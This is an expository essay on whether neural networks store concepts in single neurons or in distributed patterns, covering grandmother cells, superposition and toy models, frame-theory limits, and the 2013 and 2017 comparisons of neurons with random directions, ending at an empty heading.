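# Whether neural networks represent concepts in single neurons or across many, and what this means for testing them

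## What would it mean for a concept to sit in one neuron or in a pattern across many?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, or units, and each neuron outputs one number for each input. It multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs more accurate. Programmers don't decide what each neuron should stand for, so anyone who wants to know how a network represents dogs or sarcasm has to study its numbers after training.

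Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1980s about how neural networks represent concepts. Some think single neurons carry concepts, so a careful search might find the neuron for dogs. Others think a concept is a pattern across many neurons, and that one neuron alone means little. The disagreement matters for testing because testers must decide what a network's parts are before they can measure how much of it their tests have exercised.

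### Two neurons and four photographs

Take a layer with only two neurons and show the network four photographs. The numbers are fictitious.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog score | Outdoors score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 11 | 2 | 10 | −5 |
| Dog in a room | 15 | 5 | 15 | −5 |
| Empty field | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Dog in a field | 9 | 13 | 15 | 5 |

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer's activation vector lists the activations of all its neurons. For the dog in the room, the vector is (15, 5), which is a point in a plane, 15 steps along the axis of neuron 1 and 5 along the axis of neuron 2. For a layer of 4,000 neurons, the vector is a point in a space with 4,000 axes, one for each neuron. These axes make up the neuron basis.

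Does the photograph contain a dog? Neuron 1 alone does not settle it. Its activation is 9 for the dog in the field and 11 for the empty room, and no cut-off puts both dog photographs on one side. Neuron 2 fails in the same way, with 5 for the dog in the room and 10 for the empty field. Taken together, though, the two neurons give the dog away. Multiply the first activation by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, and add:

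0.8 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 (dog in a room)

0.8 × 9 + 0.6 × 13 = 15 (dog in a field)

The weighted sum is 10 for both photographs without a dog. The weights (0.8, 0.6) define a direction, an arrow of length 1 in the plane. The weighted sum is a dot product, which measures how far a point lies along the arrow.

A second arrow, (−0.6, 0.8), is at a right angle to the first and gives the outdoors score. The two arrows are the neuron axes rotated by about 37 degrees, and they can replace those axes without losing information. The dog in the room is (15, 5) in the neuron basis and (15, −5) in the rotated one, because 15 steps along the first arrow and 5 steps backwards along the second lead to the same point. This is a change of basis, which changes the points' coordinates without moving the points.

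Suppose a dog adds 4 to one neuron's activation and 3 to another's. "Dog" is then a pattern across two neurons, but it becomes a single coordinate if we rotate the axes so that one points along that pattern. The claim that concepts sit in single neurons is therefore a claim that the neuron axes line up with concepts better than other axes would. Vector arithmetic gives no reason to expect this, but the architecture might, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately (the neurons may form a "privileged basis").

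### From one neuron to all of them

The standard definitions come from psychology. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity across many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

Single-neuron and fully distributed representations are the ends of a scale, and most of the interesting cases lie between them. A layer of 100 neurons that can only be on or off can represent 100 concepts if each concept has its own neuron. In a sparse distributed representation, each concept might switch on a set of five neurons, which allows about 75 million patterns, with every neuron belonging to many of them. In a fully distributed representation, any combination of neurons can stand for something,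 which allows about 10³⁰ patterns. These counts slightly overstate the capacity of the distributed schemes because they assume that the layer shows one pattern at a time. When two patterns are active at once, their combination can be mistaken for a third.

The human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, appears to represent objects sparsely but not locally. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, cite an estimate from recordings there that a familiar object activates about two neurons in every thousand. Since the region has around a billion neurons, about two million respond to each object. By the same estimate, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 objects.

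Plaut and McClelland also distinguish two properties that the word "distributed" covers. Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that something activates. Perplexity is the degree to which a single neuron responds to unrelated things. A sparse representation can still have high perplexity. In the rat's hippocampus, for example, few neurons are active at a time, but the same neuron can respond to quite different places in two very similar environments. AI researchers now call a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic.

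A layer is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of concepts. Plaut and McClelland give the example of an early model of reading in which one layer has a unit for each letter in each position. This layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, since "time" activates four units and each of them is also used for many other words. Whether a researcher finds that a network's neurons stand for single concepts therefore depends on which concepts the researcher chose to look for.

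### Firing and measuring

People who say a neuron "fires" picture it as either detecting its concept or staying quiet. Neuron coverage, which counts how many neurons a set of tests has pushed past a threshold, is based on the same picture. The alternative is to treat activations as continuous quantities and combine them, as the dot product does.

The four photographs show that an event picture, which records only whether each neuron fires, can lose information. If a neuron fires when its activation exceeds 7, the empty room and the room with a dog both give neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, so the on/off values don't show whether the room contains a dog. With a threshold of 4 for neuron 2, both neurons are on for exactly the two photographs with dogs, but the on/off values no longer distinguish the room with a dog from the field with a dog. Several neurons can therefore carry a concept jointly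 through on/off values if the thresholds suit it. Whether a concept is spread over several neurons is a separate question from whether its activations are graded, although writers on both sides often treat them as one.

Hinton and colleagues derived their best-known argument for distributed representation from units that are either on or off. Suppose such units encode a dot's position in a plane, and each unit switches on when the dot falls inside its circular zone. As the dot moves along a line, the overall pattern changes whenever it crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones overlap more, so the dot crosses more edges, and accuracy grows in proportion to n × r, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. In k dimensions, it grows with n × rᵏ⁻¹. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit on its own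 becomes less precise. In a local scheme, where each unit has a separate small zone, accuracy grows only with the kth root of n.

According to Hinton and colleagues, this "coarse coding" works only if few features are present at once. Neighbouring features must also call for similar responses, because they activate nearly the same units. Hinton and colleagues also warn that a unit with graded values could hold an infinite amount of information in a single activation if its precision were unlimited. Asking how many neurons a concept needs therefore makes sense only if precision is limited.

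For brains, the evidence leans towards treating a neuron's activity as graded rather than on or off, at least in vision. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites earlier recordings in which the distribution of spike counts fits a code where every firing rate, even a weak one, carries information. Artificial neurons are built to output continuous numbers, so an analyst doesn't have to apply a threshold to them.

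### Three senses of "where the meaning lies"

Much of the disagreement over whether a concept sits in one neuron or in a pattern across many arises because "sits in" can mean three things. It can mean that an observer can read the concept from that neuron or pattern, that the network uses that neuron or pattern to compute its output, or that treating it as the unit of analysis gives people the best description of the network.

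The toy layer shows that a concept can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the layer's two neurons feed one output neuron, with weights −0.6 and 0.8. Adding a dog to the picture raises neuron 1 by 4 and neuron 2 by 3, and the effects on the output cancel, since −0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 0. The output therefore depends only on the outdoors score, although an observer could tell from the two neurons, without error, whether the picture contains a dog.

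Someone shown the photographs that activate neuron 2 most strongly would see two fields and call it the outdoors neuron. That label is short and useful, and it is enough to predict which photographs score highest. But it leaves out the 3 points that a dog adds and neuron 1's part in the outdoors score. In this example, the combination that the network computes with is different from the neuron that a person finds easiest to label.

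Real systems show the same gaps. As Plaut and McClelland point out, the retina contains all the information needed to recognise an object in view, but further visual areas have to re-represent that information before recognition is possible. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that the brain may contain neurons that fire only for one specific object or category, but question whether such neurons have any causal effect on behaviour. A neuron could respond to only one thing and still have no influence on anything downstream.

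Each sense needs its own kind of evidence. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the activations, tests whether the concept can be read out. Ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or an average to see whether the output changes, tests whether the network uses the concept. The quality of a description depends on how well the label predicts what a unit does and how much it helps the person reading it. Passing one of these tests is not evidence of passing the others, though much of the literature reads as if it were.

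### The grandmother cell and its critics

In the extreme version of the single-neuron view, one neuron stands for one specific person or thing. Such a neuron is called a "grandmother cell", after a story that the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin made up for students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon cures a patient's obsession with his mother by removing every brain cell that responds to her, then moves on to grandmother cells. Textbooks mostly used the idea as a foil, but the neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had made a serious proposal of the same kind a few years earlier, suggesting that "gnostic neurons" represent complex percepts.

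Connectionists brought artificial networks into the argument in the 1980s, when they modelled the mind as a large network of simple units. Hinton and colleagues, who belonged to this movement, argued among other things that distributed patterns help a network generalize what it learns. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections of a distributed pattern, it immediately forms some of the same association for gorillas, because their pattern is similar. With one unit per animal, this doesn't happen unless the designer adds a mechanism that spreads activation between related units. Hinton and colleagues conceded that the two schemes are then hard to tell apart, since many units are active in both. The local scheme still has a single unit for each concept, which makes it easier for a theorist to describe what the parts stand for, but they cautioned that the understanding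 this gives "can often be illusory".

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the hypothesis that each unit in a network means roughly what a word means. A conventional program can use symbols with simple meanings because it performs complicated operations on them. A network performs only simple numerical operations, and he argued that spreading activation between word-like units is too weak to judge grammar or answer questions. He concluded that the complexity has to be in the meanings, with each concept a pattern over many units and each unit part of many patterns. In one model of English past tenses, the verb "go" was a large pattern over phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The model's builders had chosen those features by hand, however, and Smolensky said he was formulating a position rather than proving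 it. His argument explains why a network might need distributed concepts, but it doesn't show that trained networks have them.

The localists' reply also came from psychology. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argued that opponents had misread the position, because a localist model contains some local representations but may also contain distributed ones. A brief commentary, *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), defends localist models as easier to understand, arguing that distributed networks are normally not open to theoretical interpretation. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers cited recordings of highly selective neurons in the brain to support localist models. His moderate version of the grandmother cell, described in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother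 cells*, responds most strongly to one familiar category and more weakly to similar ones, and recognition happens when its activity passes a threshold.

Plaut and McClelland had two main objections. The first was that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. Bowers relied partly on a single neuron, out of 850 recorded, that responded strongly to one face and weakly to another in a set of 27, but the same neuron might have responded to a twenty-eighth face. The second was that it is hard to say what "one thing" could be. People recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so a toast unit has to cover a class. But toast varies in its bread, browning and butter, and however many units the theorist adds, some distinction that matters in some context will be missing. If instead every past piece of toast has its own unit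 and all of them contribute to recognising the next one, the knowledge is distributed again.

Bowers answered that the theory covers only familiar categories. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the vividness of this tulip may come from neurons active at all levels of the visual system. This addresses the worry that the brain would run out of neurons, but it also seems to concede much to the distributed view, because a pattern across neurons now represents whatever separates one tulip from the next. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), commenting on the same article in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, preferred to measure how sparse a code is instead of sorting codes into kinds.

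Successful readout from a population of neurons, in a brain or a machine, doesn't settle the matter either, because a localist code can also produce it. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys. They found that two or three cells were enough to tell about ten faces apart and, by extrapolation, that 11 to 13 were enough for about a hundred. They took this steep growth in the number of distinguishable faces as proof of a "truly distributed" code. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) showed that localist cells can produce the same growth. For example, a cell that stands for Page's great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a picture of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell would help an observer tell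 those two apart although it stands for neither, and more cells of this sort would help more. Page simulated a network that was localist by design, using 110 faces, and reproduced the pattern in the monkey data.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports a search for such cells in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, as it processed records from a hospital emergency department. For each of the 2,304 neurons in the model's 12 layers, Knauer and Rodner scored how unusually informative its activation was about each of several groups of diagnostic codes, compared with the other neurons. They defined selectivity as the share of a neuron's total score that falls on a single group, so a perfect grandmother cell would reach 1. Most neurons were not selective for any group. The highest value was 0.73, for a last-layer neuron and the codes for congenital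 malformations, and the best neuron passed a test of statistical significance on only two of the four prediction tasks. Plaut and McClelland's objection about untested faces applies here, since the score covers only the diagnoses tested. The score also cannot show whether the model uses the information in a neuron's activation.

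## Why would a network spread its concepts across many neurons?

Neurons that each match one clear concept seem rare in large language models too, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), although some vision networks have many. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, suspected that this is because a network may have uses for far more concepts than it has neurons. A layer can hold the extra concepts by representing them as patterns across many neurons.

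### Room for more concepts than neurons

A layer of n neurons can hold n concepts if each concept gets its own neuron. Spreading the concepts across neurons doesn't by itself raise this limit. Suppose each concept has its own direction, and the next layer computes a concept's strength by taking a dot product with that direction. Other concepts will affect the result unless their directions are perpendicular to that one, and an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions.

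The limit disappears if small errors are acceptable. When two directions of length 1 are not quite perpendicular, the reading for one concept includes some of the other. This is called interference, and its size is given by the dot product of the two directions, or their overlap. Overlaps are usually small in a large layer. Two random directions in a layer of n neurons typically overlap by about 1/√n, which for 4,000 neurons is 0.016, or within a degree of a right angle.

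A short calculation shows how many such directions fit in a network with n neurons. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). N directions make about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is at most N²e^(−nε²/2). If that number is below 1, at least one choice of N directions has no such pair. For ε = 0.1, 4,000 neurons allow about 22,000 directions, all within six degrees of perpendicular to each other, and 8,000 neurons allow about 485 million.

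Storing more concepts than there are neurons in this way is called superposition. It works only if few concepts are present at once, because each one present adds interference. Some of these contributions are positive and some negative, and in a layer of n neurons, k concepts typically produce total interference of about √(k/n). In the layer of 4,000 neurons, 40 concepts produce interference of about 0.1, which is small next to a true reading of 1. A thousand concepts produce about 0.5, which would make thousands of absent concepts look half present. Most concepts are rare, which helps keep interference low. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, and few patches of a photograph contain a dog's head.

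The figure of 485 million is therefore misleading as an estimate of a network's capacity. If every concept has a fixed chance of being present, adding concepts also raises the number present at once. Elhage and colleagues applied a known mathematical limit to this case and found that the number of concepts a network can store grows only in proportion to its number of neurons, though the ratio is higher when concepts are rarer.

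### Five concepts in two neurons

Two neurons are enough to show both the benefit and the drawback of spreading concepts across neurons. In this example, five concepts, A to E, are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, so their directions form a regular pentagon. The neuron columns show each neuron's activation when only that concept is present. The neurons in this layer can output negative numbers.

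| Concept | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.191 |
| B | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0.309 | 0.618 |
| C | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 | −0.809 | 0.191 |
| D | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| E | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

When only A is present, the reading is 1 along A's direction and 0.309 along the directions of its neighbours, B and E. The network can remove this interference by adding a bias of −0.309 to every reading and applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A's reading is then 0.691 and the other four are zero. Multiplying by 1.45 brings A's reading back to 1. The pentagon is symmetrical, so this works for any concept that is present alone.

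Now suppose A and C are present together. Their patterns add up to (0.191, 0.588), which points exactly in B's direction. After the bias, A and C are both at −0.118 and B is at 0.309, so the ReLU sets A and C to zero and leaves B positive, even though B is absent. If concepts can vary in strength, no decoder could distinguish this case from B alone at a strength of 0.618, because both produce the same two activations.

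Neighbouring concepts don't have this problem. When A and B are both present, each reads 1.309, and the bias brings both back to 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also works through this case. So of the ten possible pairs, only the five neighbouring ones are read correctly.

How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If each concept is independently present in 1% of inputs, the pentagon gets about one input in 2,000 wrong. At 10% it gets one in 25 wrong, and at 50% it gets half of them wrong. Giving each neuron one concept and dropping the other three would instead miss at least one concept on about 3 inputs in 100 at the 1% rate.

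Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 responds positively to A, B and E and negatively to C and D. An activation of 0.309 could mean either B or E. Neuron 2 responds to every concept except A. A tester who tried the five concepts one at a time would see five correct answers and strong activations in both neurons, but would never see the pairs of concepts that fail.

### The toy models of 2022

The pentagon emerged when Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data. Each concept was absent with a set probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network learned to compress the list of strengths into a smaller layer and then rebuild the list. Training penalized errors on some concepts more than errors on others.

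With five concepts and two neurons, the network stored more concepts when they were sparser, meaning absent more often. When every concept was always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When concepts were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more concepts than it had neurons. In a larger test with 20 concepts and five neurons, that version kept only the five most important concepts, no matter how rare they were.

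In the purely linear network, every overlap between concepts adds to the error, and storing an extra concept never lowers the total. A ReLU can make storing extra concepts worthwhile by removing some of this interference. It sets negative readings on absent concepts to zero, so they add no error, and a negative bias lets it do the same for small positive readings.

In the simplest case, two concepts share one neuron, with one pushing its activation to 1 and the other pushing it to −1. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that if each concept is independently present with probability p, the shared neuron produces errors only when both are present, for an average squared error of 2p². Reserving the neuron for one concept and ignoring the other gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. A linear decoder, by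 contrast, can explain only half the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

Elhage and colleagues also found that networks switched abruptly between dropping a concept, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. With 400 equally important concepts and 30 neurons, the stored concepts formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Outside researchers reproduced the basic results, but the shapes may be specific to the set-up, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. According to Shi and colleagues, a different training objective favours one large group over small shapes, and correlated concepts can form clusters and cycles.

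As superposition formed, the toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. An attacker can disturb an important concept by changing many unimportant ones that overlap with it. It is unclear how far this explains adversarial examples in full-sized networks.

### What the mathematics guarantees

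By 2026, mathematicians had connected the toy models to frame theory, which studies sets of directions that outnumber the dimensions of their space. In a tight frame, the directions are spread so evenly that squaring and adding a vector's readings along them gives the same total for every vector of length 1. The pentagon is a tight frame with a total of 2.5. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that concepts in the toy models must form tight frames once they use up all the available capacity.

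In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) work out how many concepts can be present before the readings fail. They use frame theory and compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few nonzero parts from few measurements. They keep the decoder of the toy models, which takes the dot product with every direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Their other assumptions are simpler. A concept is either present or absent, the directions are given and not learned, and decoding succeeds if exactly the right concepts come out positive, whatever their values.

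If concepts occur independently at random, decoding works with high probability for up to roughly n/log N concepts at once, where n is the number of neurons and N the number of concepts. This requires directions that nearly form a tight frame and overlap little. If decoding must work for every possible combination, the limit falls to about √n, even for the best-spread directions studied. With 4,000 neurons and 22,000 concepts, the limits are about 400 and 63 concepts, ignoring constants. The second limit is lower because interference partly cancels in random combinations but all adds up in the worst one.

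One of their examples has 50 concepts in 25 neurons, with every pair overlapping by 1/7, either positively or negatively. The theorem guarantees correct decoding for any three concepts, but they also show a case in which six are present and all six are decoded correctly. A few successful tests on such a layer would therefore be weak evidence that it decodes its worst combinations correctly.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give a test for a known set of directions of length 1. For each concept, the test adds its k largest positive overlaps with other concepts to the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones. If the total is below 1 for every concept, some bias will decode any combination of up to k concepts. For the pentagon, the total is 0.309 when k = 1, which is below 1. When k = 2, it is 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.427, so no bias could have correctly decoded A and C together.

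These limits apply to one decoder, and others do better or worse, as a comparison by Shi and colleagues shows. A single linear map that must recover every combination of k concepts needs a number of neurons that grows almost as fast as k². A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs only about k log(N/k) neurons, given suitable directions. But a network's next layer can't run such a search because it computes only a weighted sum and a nonlinearity. A researcher with a good algorithm might therefore recover concepts that the next layer can't decode accurately.

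Computing with concepts also takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that must work out whether particular pairs of concepts are both present. A layer of n neurons can store exponentially many rare concepts. But if a network of that width and fixed depth can handle every task of this kind, it can produce at most about n²/log n outputs, which is still far more than one per neuron.

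### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the layer with the dog photographs, both neurons responded to both concepts, but the two directions were perpendicular, so a rotation was enough to separate them. No rotation can separate the five concepts in the pentagon, because they share only two axes.

Chance is another cause. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own. Random starting weights sometimes put several concepts on the same neuron, and training left them there. A post on the forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, raises the possibility that a network doesn't store some concepts as directions.

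Finding interpretable directions doesn't prove superposition either. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a layer's activations, can recover interpretable concepts even without superposition. It would be stronger evidence if more concepts could be read accurately from a layer than the layer has neurons.

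### Why some neurons might still hold one concept

The argument so far doesn't favour the neuron axes over any other directions. If we rotate all the directions in a linear layer and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, the network computes the same outputs. This applies to the residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that its layers read from and write to. The stream has no nonlinearity acting on each coordinate, so there is no obvious reason for a concept to line up with a single coordinate.

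A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately breaks the symmetry. The photograph of the dog in a room had neuron activations of (15, 5), which become (15, −5) along the rotated axes for "dog" and "outdoors". A ReLU on the neurons leaves this point unchanged. A ReLU on the rotated axes would turn the −5 into 0 and move the point to (12, 9) in the original coordinates, erasing the difference between an indoor scene and a neutral one. Because the choice of axes changes what the layer computes, the neurons form a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues classify the hidden neurons of MLPs this way. Reserving a neuron for one concept is a convenient way for a network to apply a nonlinear function to that concept without disturbing others.

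They tested this by training networks with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. Each number stands for a concept, and computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. Each neuron served a single concept when all the numbers were nonzero, and still did when only 30% were. When 10% were nonzero, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 1%, some neurons were highly polysemantic while others still served a single concept, usually one of the most important. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

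Many neurons in between had one main concept with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main concept, while weaker activations could come from any of the concepts. Someone who labelled such a neuron from its top examples would therefore overestimate how specific it is to the main concept.

Later experiments suggest that the training objective matters as much as sparsity. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network that Braun and colleagues (2025) trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare inputs using 50 hidden neurons. The network did better than it would have by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest, apparently by sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this to a term in the set-up that mixed the inputs together, and the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da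 Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without that term. With the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the others, so a shortage of neurons was evidently not enough to make it spread its computation. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large mistakes more, the network spread each input over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

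### The superposition catastrophe

Psychologists had already used interference to argue for selective neurons. If a network represents each item as a pattern and several items are active at once, the patterns add up to a blend that may not reveal which items went into it. This is the "superposition catastrophe", a name that goes back to von der Malsburg in 1986. It happens in the pentagon when A and C together look like B. Short-term memory has to hold several words or objects at a time, so it seems to need representations that don't blend.

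Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells, tested the idea with trained networks. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) reports that a network trained to hold several words at once developed units for single letters and words, and more of them as more words were active together. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues investigated when this happens. They built a recurrent network, whose hidden layer feeds back into itself, with 200 hidden units. The network had to repeat lists of up to nine made-up words, each made of three letters or letter pairs from a set of 30.

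Selective units appeared in only one of four conditions. The hidden units showed no recognizable pattern when the network was trained on single words, from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300, or on lists drawn from 30 words. With lists drawn from 300 words, 33 units became at least slightly selective, covering 23 of the 30 letters. By a stricter criterion, 14 letters had a selective unit. This network could also repeat lists of words it had never seen, while the one trained on lists from 30 words almost always failed. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the small vocabulary let the network guess familiar words from an ambiguous blend, whereas the large one forced it to keep the letters separate.

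The result conflicts with the claim by Hinton and colleagues that distributed patterns generalize well. But the conditions also differed in training time. The network with selective units had 15 million training trials, compared with 3 million for lists from the small vocabulary and at most 1 million for single words. Five repetitions of all four conditions gave the same pattern of results, but they don't separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of longer training.

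Bowers and colleagues also removed the selective units one at a time. On average, the network then failed on about a quarter of the words containing the unit's letter and on almost none of the others, but the effect varied widely between units. Removing one unit for the letter "i", which had a selectivity of 0.42 out of 1, made the network fail on every word with an "i". Removing another, which had a selectivity of 0.99, had no effect, perhaps because the first unit could compensate.

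The catastrophe is an argument against overlapping directions, but it doesn't by itself favor single neurons, because two perpendicular patterns don't blend ambiguously even if each involves every neuron in the layer. Bowers's network applies a nonlinearity to each hidden unit, which creates a privileged basis, as in an MLP, and could align the patterns with single units. Together, the two arguments suggest that selective neurons are most likely where many concepts are active at once and the layer has to transform them separately.

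### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

If superposition explains polysemantic neurons, common and important concepts should tend to get their own neurons, and rare ones should share. Elhage and colleagues point to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which polysemantic neurons become more frequent in later layers. Those layers respond to more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges. In language models, they found that neurons in the first MLP layer are extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if that layer separates rare cases such as "die" in English from "die" in German. These observations fit the theory, but researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons when they proposed the theory.

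Liu and colleagues (2025) derived a more exact prediction. If superposition is strong and the directions are spread evenly, a network's error should fall in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. They measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in openly available language models. Shi and colleagues see this as support for a connection, though other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

The largest gap is that nobody has a list of the concepts in a trained network. In a toy model, the researcher generates the concepts and knows how often each occurs. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a concept as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Researchers can't tell whether a property meets this definition by looking at the smaller network they are studying. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, since researchers have found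 quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

The theory doesn't predict how strongly the nonlinearity favors representing concepts in single neurons in a full-sized MLP. As sparsity changed, the toy networks ranged from having one concept per neuron to having several concepts in every neuron, and the sparsity of real concepts is unknown. To measure this effect, researchers have to compare neurons with other directions in the same trained layer.

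## Are single neurons easier to interpret than random directions?

Researchers compared single neurons with random directions in image classifiers in 2013 and 2017, and seemed to get opposite answers. The 2013 group looked at the images that activated each neuron or direction most. The 2017 group measured how well each neuron or direction picked out a known concept across a whole dataset.

### Looking at the top images

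At the time, a common way to work out what a neuron stands for was to collect the images that activate it most and look for something they share. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this search as

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all images x in I

I is a set of images that the network didn't see in training, and φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x. The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so its dot product with φ(x) is simply the activation of neuron i. "Arg max" means the image that makes this number largest. They then ran the same search with a random direction v in place of the neuron:

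x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all images x in I

Szegedy and colleagues tried both searches on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs of objects. For MNIST, they printed the top images for four neurons and four random directions. One neuron's row showed 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. One random direction's row showed 2s with a loop at the lower left. The AlexNet rows looked similarly coherent for neurons and random directions. They concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole holds most of the semantic information.

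They judged this by eye from a small selection of rows, with no score and no independent raters. They also acknowledged that top images don't explain what a network does with the rest of its inputs. Their paper became famous for its other finding, adversarial examples, but its claim about random directions was the default assumption when the second group tested it.

### Scoring neurons against labelled pictures

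In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a set of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records, for example, where a lamp is in a picture.

A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image and so produces a coarse map of activations. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations across the dataset exceed. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and marked the pixels above the threshold. The unit's score for a concept is its intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are marked, labelled or both. They called a unit a detector if its highest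 score for any concept was above 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match, and they rated a layer by how many different concepts its units detected.

A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. If a concept covers as many pixels as the unit marks, only about 8% of the marked pixels have to fall on the concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, reports scores above 0.25 for the best bus and aeroplane detectors in later networks.

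Bau and colleagues ran their main test on the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They drew a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional activation space and scored each rotated axis as if it were a unit. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. They also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the axes unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation. The further they rotated the axes, the fewer concepts they found.

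The rotation didn't affect the network's ability to classify, since the next layer can undo it. To check whether a network could also learn from the rotated version, Zhou and colleagues froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concepts fell in both.

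These results refute the claim that any direction is as interpretable as a neuron, at least for these networks and concepts. They don't show that neurons are the most interpretable axes available, because a random rotation is a weak baseline. They also don't show that each neuron detects only one thing, because Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring label for each unit. A unit or direction that tracks something outside the 1,197 concepts isn't counted as interpretable.

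The automatic labels were only moderately good. In the fifth layer, human raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

### How both results can be true

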